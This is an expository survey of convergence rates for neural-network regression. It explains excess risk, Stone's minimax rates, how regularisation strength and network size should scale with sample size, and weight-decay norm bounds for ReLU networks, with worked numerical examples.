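# How fast neural-network estimators improve with more data, and how regularisation strength is matched to sample size

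## Excess risk, rates and the balance between approximation and noise

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples. Because real examples are finite and usually noisy, a trained network only estimates the relationship behind them, and the estimate should improve as examples accumulate. Researchers in statistical learning theory try to prove how fast it improves. Their theorems about neural networks usually give the rate at which error falls as the number of examples grows, together with a recipe for regularisation, which means any device that limits how freely the network can fit its data.

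A network that is too flexible fits the noise along with the signal, while one that is too rigid cannot fit the signal. More data reduces the error from noise but not the error from rigidity, so the best amount of flexibility almost always grows with the number of examples.

### Excess risk

The standard setting is regression. Each example pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with an output

y = f(x) + noise,

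where f is an unknown function and the noise averages to zero whatever the input. There are n examples, all independent and all from one distribution. A least-squares fit looks through the functions that a given network can represent and picks the one with the smallest average squared gap between prediction and output on those n examples. What matters afterwards is the average squared gap on new examples from the same distribution, which statisticians call the risk.

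The best predictor is f, whose risk equals the variance of the noise. Any other predictor adds to this its average squared distance from f, because the noise averages to zero and the cross terms cancel. Subtracting the noise variance leaves the excess risk. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), bounds its expected value. The subtraction matters in practice. With a noise variance of 1, a network whose test loss falls from 1.019 to 1.005 seems hardly to have improved, but its excess risk has fallen to about a quarter of what it was.

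### Three sources of error

Excess risk splits exactly into three parts. Let F be the set of functions that the network can represent under its restrictions. Compare f with the member of F that has the lowest risk, then with the member of F that has the lowest training loss, then with whatever the training procedure actually returned. Each step adds a difference in risk, and the differences sum to the whole:

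excess risk = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

The approximation error is the gap between f and the best member of F. It does not depend on the sample, so reducing it requires a richer F rather than more examples.

The estimation error arises because the function in F with the lowest training loss achieves it partly by chance. Bach's textbook *Learning Theory from First Principles* (2025) bounds this error by twice the largest gap between training loss and risk anywhere in F. The factor is two because the selected function's training loss may be below its risk by up to that gap, while the training loss of the function in F with the lowest risk may be above its risk by the same amount. The estimation error grows with F, because a larger F contains more functions that could have a low training loss by chance, and it shrinks with n.

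Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added optimisation error to the earlier two-part breakdown of excess risk. They supposed that training stops once its loss is within some tolerance of the minimum. A loose tolerance saves computing time, so with a fixed time budget, fitting more examples less exactly can improve prediction. They compared four gradient methods for models linear in their weights. The stochastic methods, which update the weights from one example at a time, were the worst at minimising the training loss but predicted best within the time allowed. Their optimisation error can be negative, because a fit that stops short of the minimum may have lower risk than the function with the lowest training loss. Jiao and colleagues instead measure the term on the training loss, so it cannot be negative.

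Much of the theory assumes that optimisation error is zero and analyses the exact minimiser. This is a strong assumption for neural networks because their training loss is not convex in the weights, and a proof that gradient descent converges does not show that it converges near a global minimum.

### Rates and learning curves

The usual theorem has the form

excess risk ≤ C n^(-r),

often with extra logarithmic factors. The exponent r is the rate. The constant C does not depend on n, but it may depend on nearly everything else, including d. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the bound into a straight line, log C − r log n, so on a learning curve (test error against number of examples) with logarithmic axes the rate is the steepness of the descent. Halving the bound takes 2^(1/r) times as much data: twice as much when r = 1, four times as much when r = 1/2, and 1,024 times as much when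 r = 0.1.

Measured curves can be read the same way. Bach fits straight lines to the log-log curves of kernel ridge regression, which is least squares over a fixed, possibly infinite set of features with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. He averages 20 repetitions and chooses the penalty that minimises the true risk, which requires knowing f. The line has to be fitted to the excess risk, because raw test loss flattens out at the noise variance even while the excess risk is still falling. The fitted slope may also hold only over the range plotted. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) shows that the excess error of kernel ridge regression on noisy data can first fall at the rate for noiseless data, then cross over to a different rate as n grows.

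### Minimax rates and the curse of dimensionality

A proved rate for one method does not show whether another method could do better. Answering that requires a lower bound, which is a proof that for every method, the function class being studied contains a function on which the method's error is at least a certain size. If a method's upper bound has the same exponent as the lower bound, that exponent is the minimax rate, the best rate any method can guarantee over the whole class. Jiao and colleagues insist that both bounds must use the same function class, error measure, and distribution of inputs and noise.

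The class has to exclude some functions, because no rate can be proved without assumptions about f. Bach gives the standard argument for yes-or-no prediction. Suppose there are k equally likely inputs, with k far larger than n, and each has a fixed label chosen by a coin toss. Almost none of the inputs appear among the n examples, and on the rest any guess is right half the time, although a perfect predictor would make no mistakes. A stronger theorem keeps the problem fixed as n grows. For any sequence of errors that falls to zero, however slowly, and starts low enough, every method has some problem on which its error stays above that sequence at every n.

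The most common assumption is smoothness. A function with smoothness α = 1 changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. With α = 2 its slope obeys the same restriction, and with α = 1.5 the slope may change by a multiple of the square root of the distance. For functions with α derivatives and d inputs, Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, established the optimal rate. In terms of excess risk it is

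n^(-2α/(2α+d)).

Stone's own exponent is half of this because he measured the distance to f and not its square.

For α = 1, a simple method is enough to prove the upper bound. It divides the input cube into cells of side h and predicts, in each cell, the average output of the examples that fall there. Within a cell f varies by about h, which adds about h² to the squared error. Each cell holds about nh^d examples, so averaging leaves a noise error of about 1/(nh^d). The two errors are equal when h = n^(-1/(2+d)), which gives a total error of about n^(-2/(2+d)). This is Stone's rate.

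The lower bound, as Jiao and colleagues present it, uses a family of functions too similar to tell apart. The cube is divided into m^d cells, and in each cell a function is either flat or has a bump. Smoothness α limits a bump of width 1/m to a height of about m^(-α), so a method that is wrong about a fixed share of the cells has a squared error of about m^(-2α). Because the bumps are low relative to the noise, each example provides only about m^(-2α) of information about which of the m^d cells have bumps. When n·m^(-2α) is well below m^d, every method therefore gets a fixed share of the cells wrong. The coarsest grid on which this happens has m of about n^(1/(2α+d)), and the squared error is again n^(-2α/(2α+d)). The exponents match, but the proof uses Gaussian noise, whereas the review's upper bounds for networks assume bounded noise, so the two bounds do not cover exactly the same problem.

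The trouble lies in the d in the denominator. For a function with two derivatives:

| Inputs d | Rate for α = 2 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times as much |
| 100 | 0.038 | 67 million times as much |

This is the curse of dimensionality. The exponent depends only on the ratio of α to d, so a function of 100 inputs would need 20 derivatives to be estimated at the same rate as a function of 10 inputs with two. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and with α = 2 halving the error would take 2^769 times as much data. Networks learn from such images, so either the images or the functions that label them must have structure that smoothness alone does not describe.

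Jiao and colleagues survey what that structure might be. If the inputs lie exactly on a smooth surface of lower dimension inside the cube, the surface's dimension replaces d in the exponent, though the constant may still depend on d. If f depends on a few combinations of the inputs, or is a chain of functions that each take few inputs, the rate can depend on those smaller numbers instead of d. Unusual activation functions (the nonlinear steps inside a network) can also let a small network represent f very well, but there may be no method that can find that representation from noisy data.

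### The balance behind most of the proofs

The cell-averaging method already contains the argument that most rate proofs share. The side h was its regularisation setting, and as h grew one error rose while the other fell. For networks the setting is often the regularisation strength λ, which multiplies a penalty on the weights in the training objective:

average loss over the n examples + λ × penalty.

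A large λ confines the fit to simple functions. The typical bound then has two competing terms:

excess risk ≤ Aλ^a + B/(nλ^b).

The first term is the approximation error, and a measures how quickly it falls to zero as λ shrinks. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (2024) defines this term for networks with one hidden layer as the smallest achievable sum of excess risk and λ times the weight norm, a measure of the total size of the weights. If some network with weight norm M equals f exactly, that sum is at most λM, so a = 1. When no network of finite norm matches f, a is typically less than 1.

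The second term is the estimation error due to noise. For penalised least squares, it is roughly the noise variance times an effective number of free parameters, divided by n. Bach describes this number as a soft count of the directions in the data that the penalty leaves free, and b measures how fast it grows as λ shrinks.

Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives

λ = (bB / (aAn))^(1/(a+b)).

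The best λ therefore shrinks like n^(-1/(a+b)), and at that λ both terms of the bound shrink like n^(-a/(a+b)). Cell averaging fits the same pattern, with h in place of λ, a = 2 and b = d.

For example, if A = B = 1, a = 1 and b = 1/2, the best λ falls as n^(-2/3), and the error at that λ falls at the same rate.

| n | λ | Approximation error | Noise error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0063 (best) | 0.0063 | 0.0126 | 0.019 |
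| 8,000 | 0.0016 (best) | 0.0016 | 0.0031 | 0.0047 |
| 8,000 | 0.0063 (unchanged) | 0.0063 | 0.0016 | 0.0079 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000063 (best) | 0.000063 | 0.000126 | 0.00019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0063 (unchanged) | 0.0063 | 0.000013 | 0.0063 |

With eight times the data and a retuned λ, the error falls to a quarter of its previous value. With the old λ it falls only to about 0.0079, and more data cannot take it below 0.0063, the approximation error at that λ. The unchanged λ would not look like a mistake at first on a learning curve, because the log-log slope between 1,000 and 8,000 examples is about 0.42, a respectable rate, and the curve flattens only later.

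The constant factor in λ matters much less than the exponent of n. In this example, doubling the best λ raises the total by about 14 per cent at every n, and halving it raises the total by about 11 per cent, so neither changes the rate. The wrong exponent does change the rate. The approximation error dominates if λ falls as n^(-1/2), and the noise dominates if λ falls as 1/n. Both schedules slow the rate from 2/3 to 1/2.

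Ridge regression, which is least squares on d fixed features with a penalty on the squared weights, is an example with a = b = 1. Bach's bound on its excess risk, with error measured at the same inputs as the training data, is smallest when λ is proportional to 1/√n. The bound is then a constant over √n, and the constant does not depend explicitly on d. Least squares with no penalty has the bound σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance. This bound shrinks faster as n grows, but it can be larger at small n because it is proportional to d. With d = 100 and all the other constants equal to 1, the bounds are 100/n without the penalty and 1/√n with it, so the penalised bound is smaller until n reaches 10,000.

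In kernel ridge regression, knowing the best error rate for a problem is not enough to set λ, because the right λ also depends on the kernel's smoothness. Suppose f has smoothness t and the kernel, which fixes the features, has smoothness s, with s at least t but at most t + d/2. Bach's balance gives λ of order n^(-2s/(2t+d)) and an error of order n^(-2t/(2t+d)), which is Stone's rate. With one input (d = 1) and t = 1, λ should fall as n^(-2/3) for a kernel with s = 1 and as 1/n for a kernel with s = 3/2. Both kernels reach an error of order n^(-2/3).

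The formula for the best λ also depends on quantities that practitioners rarely know, such as the noise variance, the size of the true weights and, through a, the smoothness of f. The resulting λ minimises an upper bound on the risk rather than the risk itself. Bach makes both points about ridge regression and recommends choosing λ by testing candidates on held-out data.

The setting need not be a penalty, because the same arithmetic applies when network size, a cap on the weight norm or the time at which training stops replaces λ. Bottou and Bousquet point out that restricting F by a cap on a measure of complexity controls the same trade-off as penalising that measure with a suitable λ. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) treats gradient training as the regulariser, with an approximation error and an estimation error at each moment of training.

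### Averaged and summed losses

Two papers that agree can appear to disagree because their notation differs. Some minimise the average loss over the n examples plus λ times the penalty, as above, while others minimise the total loss plus Λ times the penalty. Multiplying the averaged objective by n doesn't change its minimiser, so the two procedures are the same whenever Λ = nλ. Bach writes ridge regression with the averaged loss, and nλ appears in the formula for its solution.

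In the worked example, the best λ falls from 0.0063 at 1,000 examples to 0.0016 at 8,000. When the loss is summed over examples instead of averaged, the same settings become 6.3 and 12.6. Identical fits can therefore be reported as needing weaker or stronger regularisation as data accumulate, depending on which form is used. In general, the summed weight scales as n^(1 − 1/(a+b)), so it rises with n when a + b is above 1, stays constant when it equals 1 and falls when it is below 1.

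The phrase "constant regularisation" is ambiguous for the same reason. With an averaged loss, a constant λ leaves the floor shown in the table. With a summed loss, a constant Λ means that λ falls as 1/n, which removes the floor but lets in more noise than necessary. In the example, keeping Λ at 6.3 gives an error of about 0.0004 at a million examples, roughly twice the best achievable, while a constant λ gives 33 times the best. From here on, λ refers to the weight used with an averaged loss, and a weight from a paper that uses a summed loss is divided by n to give λ.

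The averaged form is also usual in neural-network software, which computes the mean loss over each batch of examples. Keeping the same weight-decay coefficient (which sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero) as the training set grows therefore roughly means holding λ constant.

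## Bounds that control the number of weights

The most direct way to limit how freely a network can fit its data is to limit its number of weights, W. Theorems that take this approach specify how fast W should grow with the sample size, n.

Nearly all of these bounds concern networks with the ReLU activation, max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Such a network is a piecewise linear function of its inputs.

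### Balancing network size for a smooth function

Suppose f has smoothness α and d inputs, and the input cube is divided into K^d cells of side 1/K. By Taylor's theorem, a suitable polynomial in each cell approximates f with error at most a constant times K^(-α). The number of coefficients in each polynomial depends on α and d but not on K, so about K^d numbers describe the whole approximation. If a network can store and use these numbers with about W = K^d weights, its error at any point is about W^(-α/d) and its squared error is about W^(-2α/d).

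For a given input, the network has to find the right cell, retrieve its coefficients and evaluate the polynomial. The last step involves multiplication, which a piecewise linear function cannot do exactly. Schmidt-Hieber (2017) approximates it in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*. A product reduces to squares, because xy = ((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4, and the curve x(1−x) is an infinite sum of triangle waves, each with twice as many peaks as the one before and a quarter of the height. One ReLU layer can turn each wave into the next, so m layers produce the first m waves, whose sum is within 2^(-m) of the curve, or less than one in a million for twenty layers. Because this bound halves with each layer, the depth in these theorems usually grows like log n. Depth also allows ReLU networks to benefit from smoothness beyond α = 2, which methods based on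 piecewise linear fits ordinarily cannot do.

The estimation error depends on how many distinguishable functions the network can represent. The covering number of a class at accuracy δ is the smallest number of functions needed to come within δ of every member of the class. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, rounding each weight to a fine grid changes the output only slightly, so the rounded networks form a finite list that covers the class. Each extra weight multiplies the length of this list by the number of grid values, so the logarithm of the length is about W, the number of weights, times a log factor. When a least-squares fit chooses among N candidates using n noisy examples, the candidate that happens to match the noise best gains an advantage of order (log N)/n. The estimation error is therefore about W/n, up to log factors.

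Schmidt-Hieber's bound also grows with the number of layers, because later layers can amplify a rounding error made in an early one. The bound counts only non-zero weights, which he calls active, so a network may have more potential weights than examples as long as most of the weights are zero.

Setting W^(-2α/d) equal to W/n gives

W = n^(d/(2α+d)), with excess risk of about n^(-2α/(2α+d)),

which is Stone's rate. For α = 2 and d = 10, W grows as n^(5/7) and the error falls as n^(-2/7). With all constants and log factors set to 1:

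| n | W | Cells per side of the cube | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 139 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 19,300 | 2.7 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2,700,000 | 4.4 | 0.0027 |

Even with a billion examples, noise limits the grid to four or five cells along each input. The network has 7 examples per weight in the first row and about 370 in the last.

### Functions built from simple pieces

Changing the network's size cannot beat Stone's rate, because no method can do so without stronger assumptions about f. Schmidt-Hieber obtained faster rates by assuming that f is a composition of functions, f = g_q(…g_1(g_0(x))), in which each component of the i-th stage depends on at most t_i variables and has smoothness α_i. These stages describe f rather than the layers of the network, and the network can be fitted without specifying where one stage ends and the next begins.

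The proof approximates every component with a small network of its own and feeds the outputs of one stage into the next. Errors travel along the chain. If a later function has bounded slope, it passes on an early error in proportion, but a function like the square root can turn an error of 0.01 into one of 0.1. The theorem allows for this with an effective smoothness, α_i* = α_i multiplied by min(α_j, 1) for every later stage j. The rate is then that of the hardest stage:

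φ = the largest, over the stages i, of n^(-2α_i*/(2α_i*+t_i)).

The number of inputs d appears in the exponent only if some stage uses all of them at once. The theorem requires about nφ·log n active weights, a depth of order log n and layers at least about nφ wide. The excess risk is then at most a constant times φ·log³n. A correction by Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023) changes the depth condition and the constants but not the rate. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can do better than φ over the whole class, provided that no stage depends on more variables than the earlier stages supply. The upper and lower bounds both assume Gaussian noise, so they cover the same problem.

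Take an additive model with ten inputs, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_10(x_10), where each f_i has two derivatives. The first stage consists of functions of one variable with smoothness 2, which gives an exponent of 4/(4+1) = 4/5. The second stage adds the ten results. A sum is infinitely differentiable, so we can assign it smoothness 20, which gives 40/(40+10) = 4/5 again. The rate is therefore n^(-4/5), compared with n^(-2/7) for an arbitrary function with two derivatives and ten inputs. With a million examples, these rates are about 0.000016 and 0.019, and the number of active weights in the theorem is of order n^(1/5)·log n, or about 220.

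Applying a link function h to the sum can slow this rate. If h has smoothness 1/2, as the square root does, the effective smoothness of the f_i drops from 2 to 1, which lowers their exponent to 2/3. The exponent for h is 1/2, and because it is the smaller of the two, it determines the rate.

Schmidt-Hieber shows that wavelet series estimators can converge more slowly than these rates. Such estimators represent f as a weighted sum of fixed, localised waves and estimate the weights, or coefficients, from data. Estimating a coefficient adds about 1/n to the squared error, while dropping it adds the square of the coefficient. He constructs a function of the form h(x_1 + … + x_d), where h has smoothness α of at most 1, with about 2^(jd) coefficients at resolution 2^(-j), all with squares of about 2^(-j(2α+d)). At the resolution where those squares equal 1/n, estimating and dropping add the same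 error, and the total is about 2^(jd)/n = n^(-2α/(2α+d)). For α = 1 and d = 10, the wavelet error therefore falls no faster than n^(-1/6), while the network's falls as n^(-2/3), ignoring logs. At these rates, halving the error takes 64 times as much data with wavelets and 2.8 times as much with the network.

The gap arises because the function varies in only one direction, which runs diagonally across the cube. Small axis-aligned waves therefore have to cover the whole space, while a single neuron can compute x_1 + … + x_d. The comparison somewhat favours networks, since statisticians already had specialised methods for additive functions and for functions of one weighted sum, and those methods also reach one-variable rates. The network's advantage is that the same estimator works for all these structures without the user specifying which one applies.

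### Networks without a sparsity constraint

Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved a similar result by a different method. Their model was motivated by complex technical systems built from modules that each use only a few quantities. It builds f in levels from functions of at most d* variables, starting with d* weighted sums of the inputs. Least squares over a matching family of networks achieves the rate n^(-2α/(2α+d*)), times a factor that *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) gives as (log n)³. Earlier work covered only α ≤ 1. With d* = 5, the exponent is 2/7 at α = 1 and 4/9 at α = 2. On simulated data with many inputs, Bauer and Kohler's networks outperformed other nonparametric estimators when f followed the model.

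The networks in Bauer and Kohler's theorem have connections only where the assumed structure of f has them. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem allows any pattern of connections but limits the number of nonzero weights, so an exact least-squares fit would have to search over every way of placing them. Both requirements are awkward in practice, and they raised the question of whether good convergence rates depend on sparsity.

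Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, showed that they do not. Their networks use every connection between neighbouring layers, and the only settings are width and depth. If t and α belong to the hardest piece of f, there are two ways to choose them:

- depth of order log n, and width of order n^(t/(2(2α+t)));
- constant width, and depth of order n^(t/(2(2α+t)))·log n.

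For t = 10, α = 2 and a million examples, the power of n is 139. Two adjacent layers of 139 neurons have about 19,300 connections between them, the same as W in the table above, so the wide version uses a similar number of weights to the sparse network.

The deep version needs only about 139 weights, up to constants and logs. A network of constant width with W weights can achieve a squared error of about W^(-4α/d), where the earlier argument gave W^(-2α/d). It packs several coefficients into the digits of one weight, and later layers extract them one at a time. The final rate is no better, because a larger estimation error offsets the gain. For fully connected networks of width N and depth L, the logarithm of the covering number is about N²L²·log N, although the network has only about N²L weights, so the weight count understates how much noise a very deep network can fit. In a rejoinder to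 comments on his paper, Schmidt-Hieber noted that the best approximation by such deep networks requires weights that change discontinuously with f, which may mean that training is unstable.

Log factors can outweigh the power of n at any realistic sample size. Kohler and Langer's bound contains (log n)^6. For the additive model above, with the constant set to 1, the bound is about 110 at a million examples and does not fall below 1 until n reaches about 20 billion. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, give a similar example. With α = 1 and d = 10, a factor of (log n)^4 makes the bound rise with n until n passes 10^10. They reduced the factor to (log n)^(2α/(2α+d)), so the bound falls from n = 3 onwards.

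Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, then removed the log factors from the upper bound for functions with smoothness α on the whole cube, so that it matches Stone's lower bound up to a constant. Earlier constructions used about log K digits for each Taylor coefficient. Because f is smooth, the coefficients of neighbouring cells follow a regular pattern, so Nagler's network stores only their higher-order differences, at one digit each. The result holds for any width N and depth L with N²L²·log N of order n^(d/(2α+d)), and all the weights stay bounded.

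### Functions of uneven smoothness

Smoothness α is set by a function's roughest spot, so a function that is flat apart from one sharp step has almost no smoothness, although it is simple. Besov spaces instead limit the average roughness over the cube, so they admit functions with a few jumps or spikes. Taiji Suzuki showed in 2019 that sparse deep ReLU networks also reach the rate n^(-2α/(2α+d)) over these spaces, up to log factors, with α now the average smoothness. When the spaces admit enough local roughness, linear methods cannot match that rate.

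A linear method, such as cell averaging or kernel ridge regression at a fixed λ, predicts with a weighted sum of the outputs, where the weights depend only on the inputs. The noise error of such a method does not depend on f, and its squared bias is a convex function of f, so its worst error over a set of functions equals its worst error over all mixtures of those functions. Functions of one input with a single jump have only a location and a height to estimate, but their mixtures include every function of bounded total variation. Over that set no linear method does better than n^(-1/2), while the best nonlinear methods reach n^(-2/3). Deep networks can follow the jump because training places their kinks according to the data. *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, by Hayakawa and Suzuki, compares deep learning with other procedures for functions with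 sparse descriptions.

Smoothness may also differ from one input to another. The minimax exponent is then 2/(2 + s), where s is the sum of the reciprocals of the smoothness values. If f has two derivatives along two of its ten inputs and 20 along the other eight, s is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the exponent is about 0.59. With two derivatives along all ten, s is 5 and the exponent is 2/7, as before. *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) shows that fully connected networks achieve the minimax rate for such functions up to log factors, a result earlier work had established for sparse networks. For chains of such functions, its bound does not always match the known lower bound.

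### Data near a low-dimensional set

The inputs may have structure even when f has none. Photographs, for example, fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Nagler and Langer measure this with the Minkowski dimension, which is d* for a set if the number of cubes of side ε needed to cover it grows like ε^(-d*). For inputs on such a set, the Taylor argument needs coefficients only for the cells that the set touches, about K^(d*) of them, and the excess risk falls as n^(-2α/(2α+d*)), up to logarithmic factors. The main difficulty in the proof is finding those cells, because they may not follow any simple numbering. Nagler and Langer solve this with a new result on how compactly a network can memorise arbitrary points.

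Real data would at best lie near such a set, and a thin layer around a three-dimensional surface strictly has the full dimension of the space. The theorem still applies because it counts cubes only at the scale of the cells. For α = 2 and d* = 3, the cells have a side of about n^(-1/7), which is 0.14 at a million examples. If the data stray from the surface by up to 0.01, the extra thickness starts to matter only when the side falls to about 0.03, at about 50 billion examples. Until then the exponent is 4/7, regardless of the number of inputs. *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression* treats the same problem for distributions that concentrate near low-dimensional sets, using a dimension that may depend on n.

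Nagler and Langer also combine the two kinds of structure. Each piece of a chain may depend on few variables or receive inputs that lie near a low-dimensional set, and the rate again depends on the hardest piece. This helps when the quantities computed inside a network are simpler than its inputs, as measurements on trained networks suggest they are. Nearest-neighbour averaging, which predicts with the mean output of the closest examples, also adapts to the dimension of the data, so low-dimensional data do not favour networks in particular.

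### Classification

When outputs are labels, 0 or 1, f(x) is the probability that the label is 1, and the best classifier predicts 1 wherever f(x) exceeds 1/2. A network can estimate f by least squares and predict 1 wherever its estimate exceeds 1/2. The relevant measure is then the excess error rate, which is the network's error rate minus that of the best classifier.

An error in estimating f increases the classification error only where the estimate and f fall on opposite sides of 1/2, so the excess classification error depends on how many inputs have f(x) close to 1/2. The margin condition, also called the low-noise condition, limits the share of inputs with f(x) within t of 1/2 to a constant multiple of t^κ. With κ = 0 this is no restriction, and a large κ means that few inputs have f(x) close to 1/2.

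A regression exponent r becomes an exponent of r(1+κ)/(2+κ) for the excess error rate. Inputs within t of ambiguity contribute at most about t·t^κ to the excess error rate. On any other input, the estimate falls on the wrong side only if its error exceeds t, and such inputs contribute at most about E/t in total, where E is the mean squared error of the estimate. Balancing the two bounds gives t = E^(1/(2+κ)) and an excess error rate of about E^((1+κ)/(2+κ)). For α = 2 and d = 10, the exponent r(1+κ)/(2+κ) is 0.14 with no margin condition, 0.19 with κ = 1, and close to 0.29 when κ is large.

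A bound on the largest error, instead of the mean squared error, would give a much faster rate. Mistakes would then occur only where f is within that error of 1/2, and the exponent would be α(1+κ)/(2α+d), up to logs, which is 0.86 for κ = 5. If f stayed a fixed distance from 1/2, the classifier would make no mistakes once the largest error was smaller than that distance. The regression theorems above bound only the mean squared error, so they do not give these faster rates by themselves. The calculation still supports the point in Schmidt-Hieber's rejoinder that image recognition should need far fewer examples than the regression rates imply. Most of its labels are correct and the classes are often well separated, so the task is closer to interpolating clean data than to removing noise.

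### How well the assumptions match trained networks

All these theorems require the capacity of the network to be well below n. In a published discussion of Schmidt-Hieber's paper, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) compared this requirement with VGG-19, an image classifier trained on about 1.2 million photographs. VGG-19 has about 143 million weights, 123 million of them in its fully connected layers. Even for a rate as slow as n^(-2/7), Schmidt-Hieber's formula would allow only about 310,000 active weights at that sample size, if its constant were 1. The trained weights of the first fully connected layer also showed no sign of sparsity, and their distribution was close to a bell curve. Schmidt-Hieber replied that pruning, which deletes weights after training, can remove about 90 per cent of the weights in such layers without loss of accuracy. That would still leave roughly ten times as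 many weights as photographs. Theories based on the size of the weights rather than their number are better suited to such networks.

Training may also never find the fit that the theorems describe. Schmidt-Hieber's result covers any procedure that returns a network from the sparse class, not only the exact least-squares minimiser, and its bound includes the optimisation error, measured on the training loss. The rate holds if this error is no larger than about φ·log³n; otherwise the excess risk is proportional to the error. The result leaves open whether gradient methods make the error small enough.

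Ghorbani and colleagues tested a case in which trained networks appear not to reach the theoretical bounds. They generated noiseless data from two functions of a single weighted sum of 500 inputs. Both functions are infinitely smooth, so the theory predicts an excess risk of about (log n)²/n for each. The researchers built the second function so that no polynomial of degree four or less could capture any part of it. Networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained by stochastic gradient descent on 75,000 to 250,000 examples, learned the first function easily but had difficulty with the second at every depth, even though the data contained enough information to learn it. Schmidt-Hieber pointed to another simulation study in which networks came close to the theoretical bounds on regression problems, though only with careful initialisation.

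Very large networks fail the condition differently, because they can fit the training data exactly, including the noise, and so reach a lower training loss than any network in the sparse class. Schmidt-Hieber's rejoinder analyses a simplified network with one input, one hidden layer and fixed first-layer weights. Stochastic gradient descent started from zero leads to nearly the smoothest curve through all the noisy points, and this curve does not converge to f as n grows. He concluded that some further regularisation is needed to make the network smooth the data.

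The right W, like the best λ, depends on unknown properties of f. In Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, an upper bound on the smoothness is enough to set the depth, and a width of n always suffices, but the right number of active weights depends on the smoothness itself. With d = 10, a network sized for α = 2 when α is really 1 has too few weights, and its exponent is 0.14 instead of the best possible 0.17. A network sized for α = 1 when α is really 2 has too many, and its exponent is 0.17 instead of 0.29. Schmidt-Hieber conjectured that a penalty on the number of active weights could find the right size automatically. Kohler and Langer suggest choosing the width and depth on held-out data, as Bach does for λ, with about half the sample set aside.

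## Bounds that control the size of the weights

Bounds that require fewer weights than training examples do not cover VGG-19, which has more than a hundred weights for every photograph in its training set. Jiao and colleagues note that such bounds are vacuous for networks of this kind, meaning they guarantee nothing. The alternative is to limit the size of the weights but not their number. For ReLU regression, limiting the size of the weight matrices gives a bound on estimation error that does not depend on the network's width, although it still depends on depth. The sharpest results are for networks with one hidden layer, where weight decay controls the relevant measure of size.

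### Weight decay as a weight-norm penalty

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons computes

f(x) = a_1 max(0, w_1·x) + … + a_N max(0, w_N·x).

Here w_i lists the input weights of neuron i and a_i is its output weight. The input x has an extra entry fixed at 1, so w_i includes the neuron's constant offset. Training with weight decay aims to minimise

average loss + (λ/2) × (sum of all squared weights).

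The gradient of the second term is λ times the weights, so every step of plain gradient descent shrinks each weight by the same small proportion.

Multiplying w_i by a positive number t multiplies the neuron's activation by t, and dividing a_i by t cancels the change. The function stays the same but the sum of squares does not. A neuron with a = 8 and input weights of length 2 contributes (64 + 4)/2 = 34 to half the sum of squares. With t = 2 both numbers become 4 and the contribution falls to 16. No other t gives less, because the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means says that

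(a² + ‖w‖²)/2 ≥ |a|·‖w‖,

with equality only when |a| = ‖w‖, and rescaling leaves the product on the right at 16.

Half the sum of squares is therefore at least the weight norm, the sum of |a_i|·‖w_i‖ over the neurons, and rescaling can always make the two equal. Minimising the average loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squares thus gives the same functions as minimising the average loss plus λ times the weight norm. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this in a few lines and credit the observation to a 2015 paper by Neyshabur and colleagues. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, trace the step that uses the inequality to work on matrix factorisation from 2004.

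*On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) shows that the weight-decay penalty also guarantees that the objective has a minimiser for any λ above zero. Without the penalty, the training loss may have no minimiser, because two neurons can approximate a sudden step more and more closely, but only with weights that grow without limit.

Because of this equivalence, weight decay on both layers favours networks with few active neurons, although it looks like a ridge penalty. When each neuron is rescaled so that its input weights have length 1 and its output weight is c_i, the weight norm is the sum of the |c_i|, whereas ridge regression on fixed features penalises the sum of the c_i². Splitting a coefficient of 1 evenly among 100 similar features reduces the sum of squares to 1/100, so ridge regression favours the split, but the sum of absolute values stays at 1. A penalty on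 absolute values tends to leave most coefficients at exactly zero.

*Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Parhi and Nowak, 2021) shows that if the network also has an unpenalised linear term, some minimiser uses at most n − (d+1) neurons, even when the search covers infinitely wide networks. Widening the network further does not lower the minimum, so the bounds need not depend on width.

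### Functions with a finite weight norm

To use the weight norm in a rate theorem, one needs a class of target functions that matches it. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks*, define the variation space as follows. A function f belongs to it if, for some number M, networks with weight norm at most M come as close to f as desired when they are wide enough. The smallest such M is the variation norm of f. Yang and Zhou write the same idea as an integral,

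f(x) = ∫ max(0, v·x) dμ(v),

over all input-weight vectors v of length 1. The signed measure μ gives each v its output weight, and the norm is the smallest total mass of μ that produces f.

With one input, the norm is the total change in the slope of f, apart from the linear part of f. A curve whose slope rises from 0 to 3 and then falls to −1 has a norm of 3 + 4 = 7, whether the slope changes gradually or at two sharp corners.

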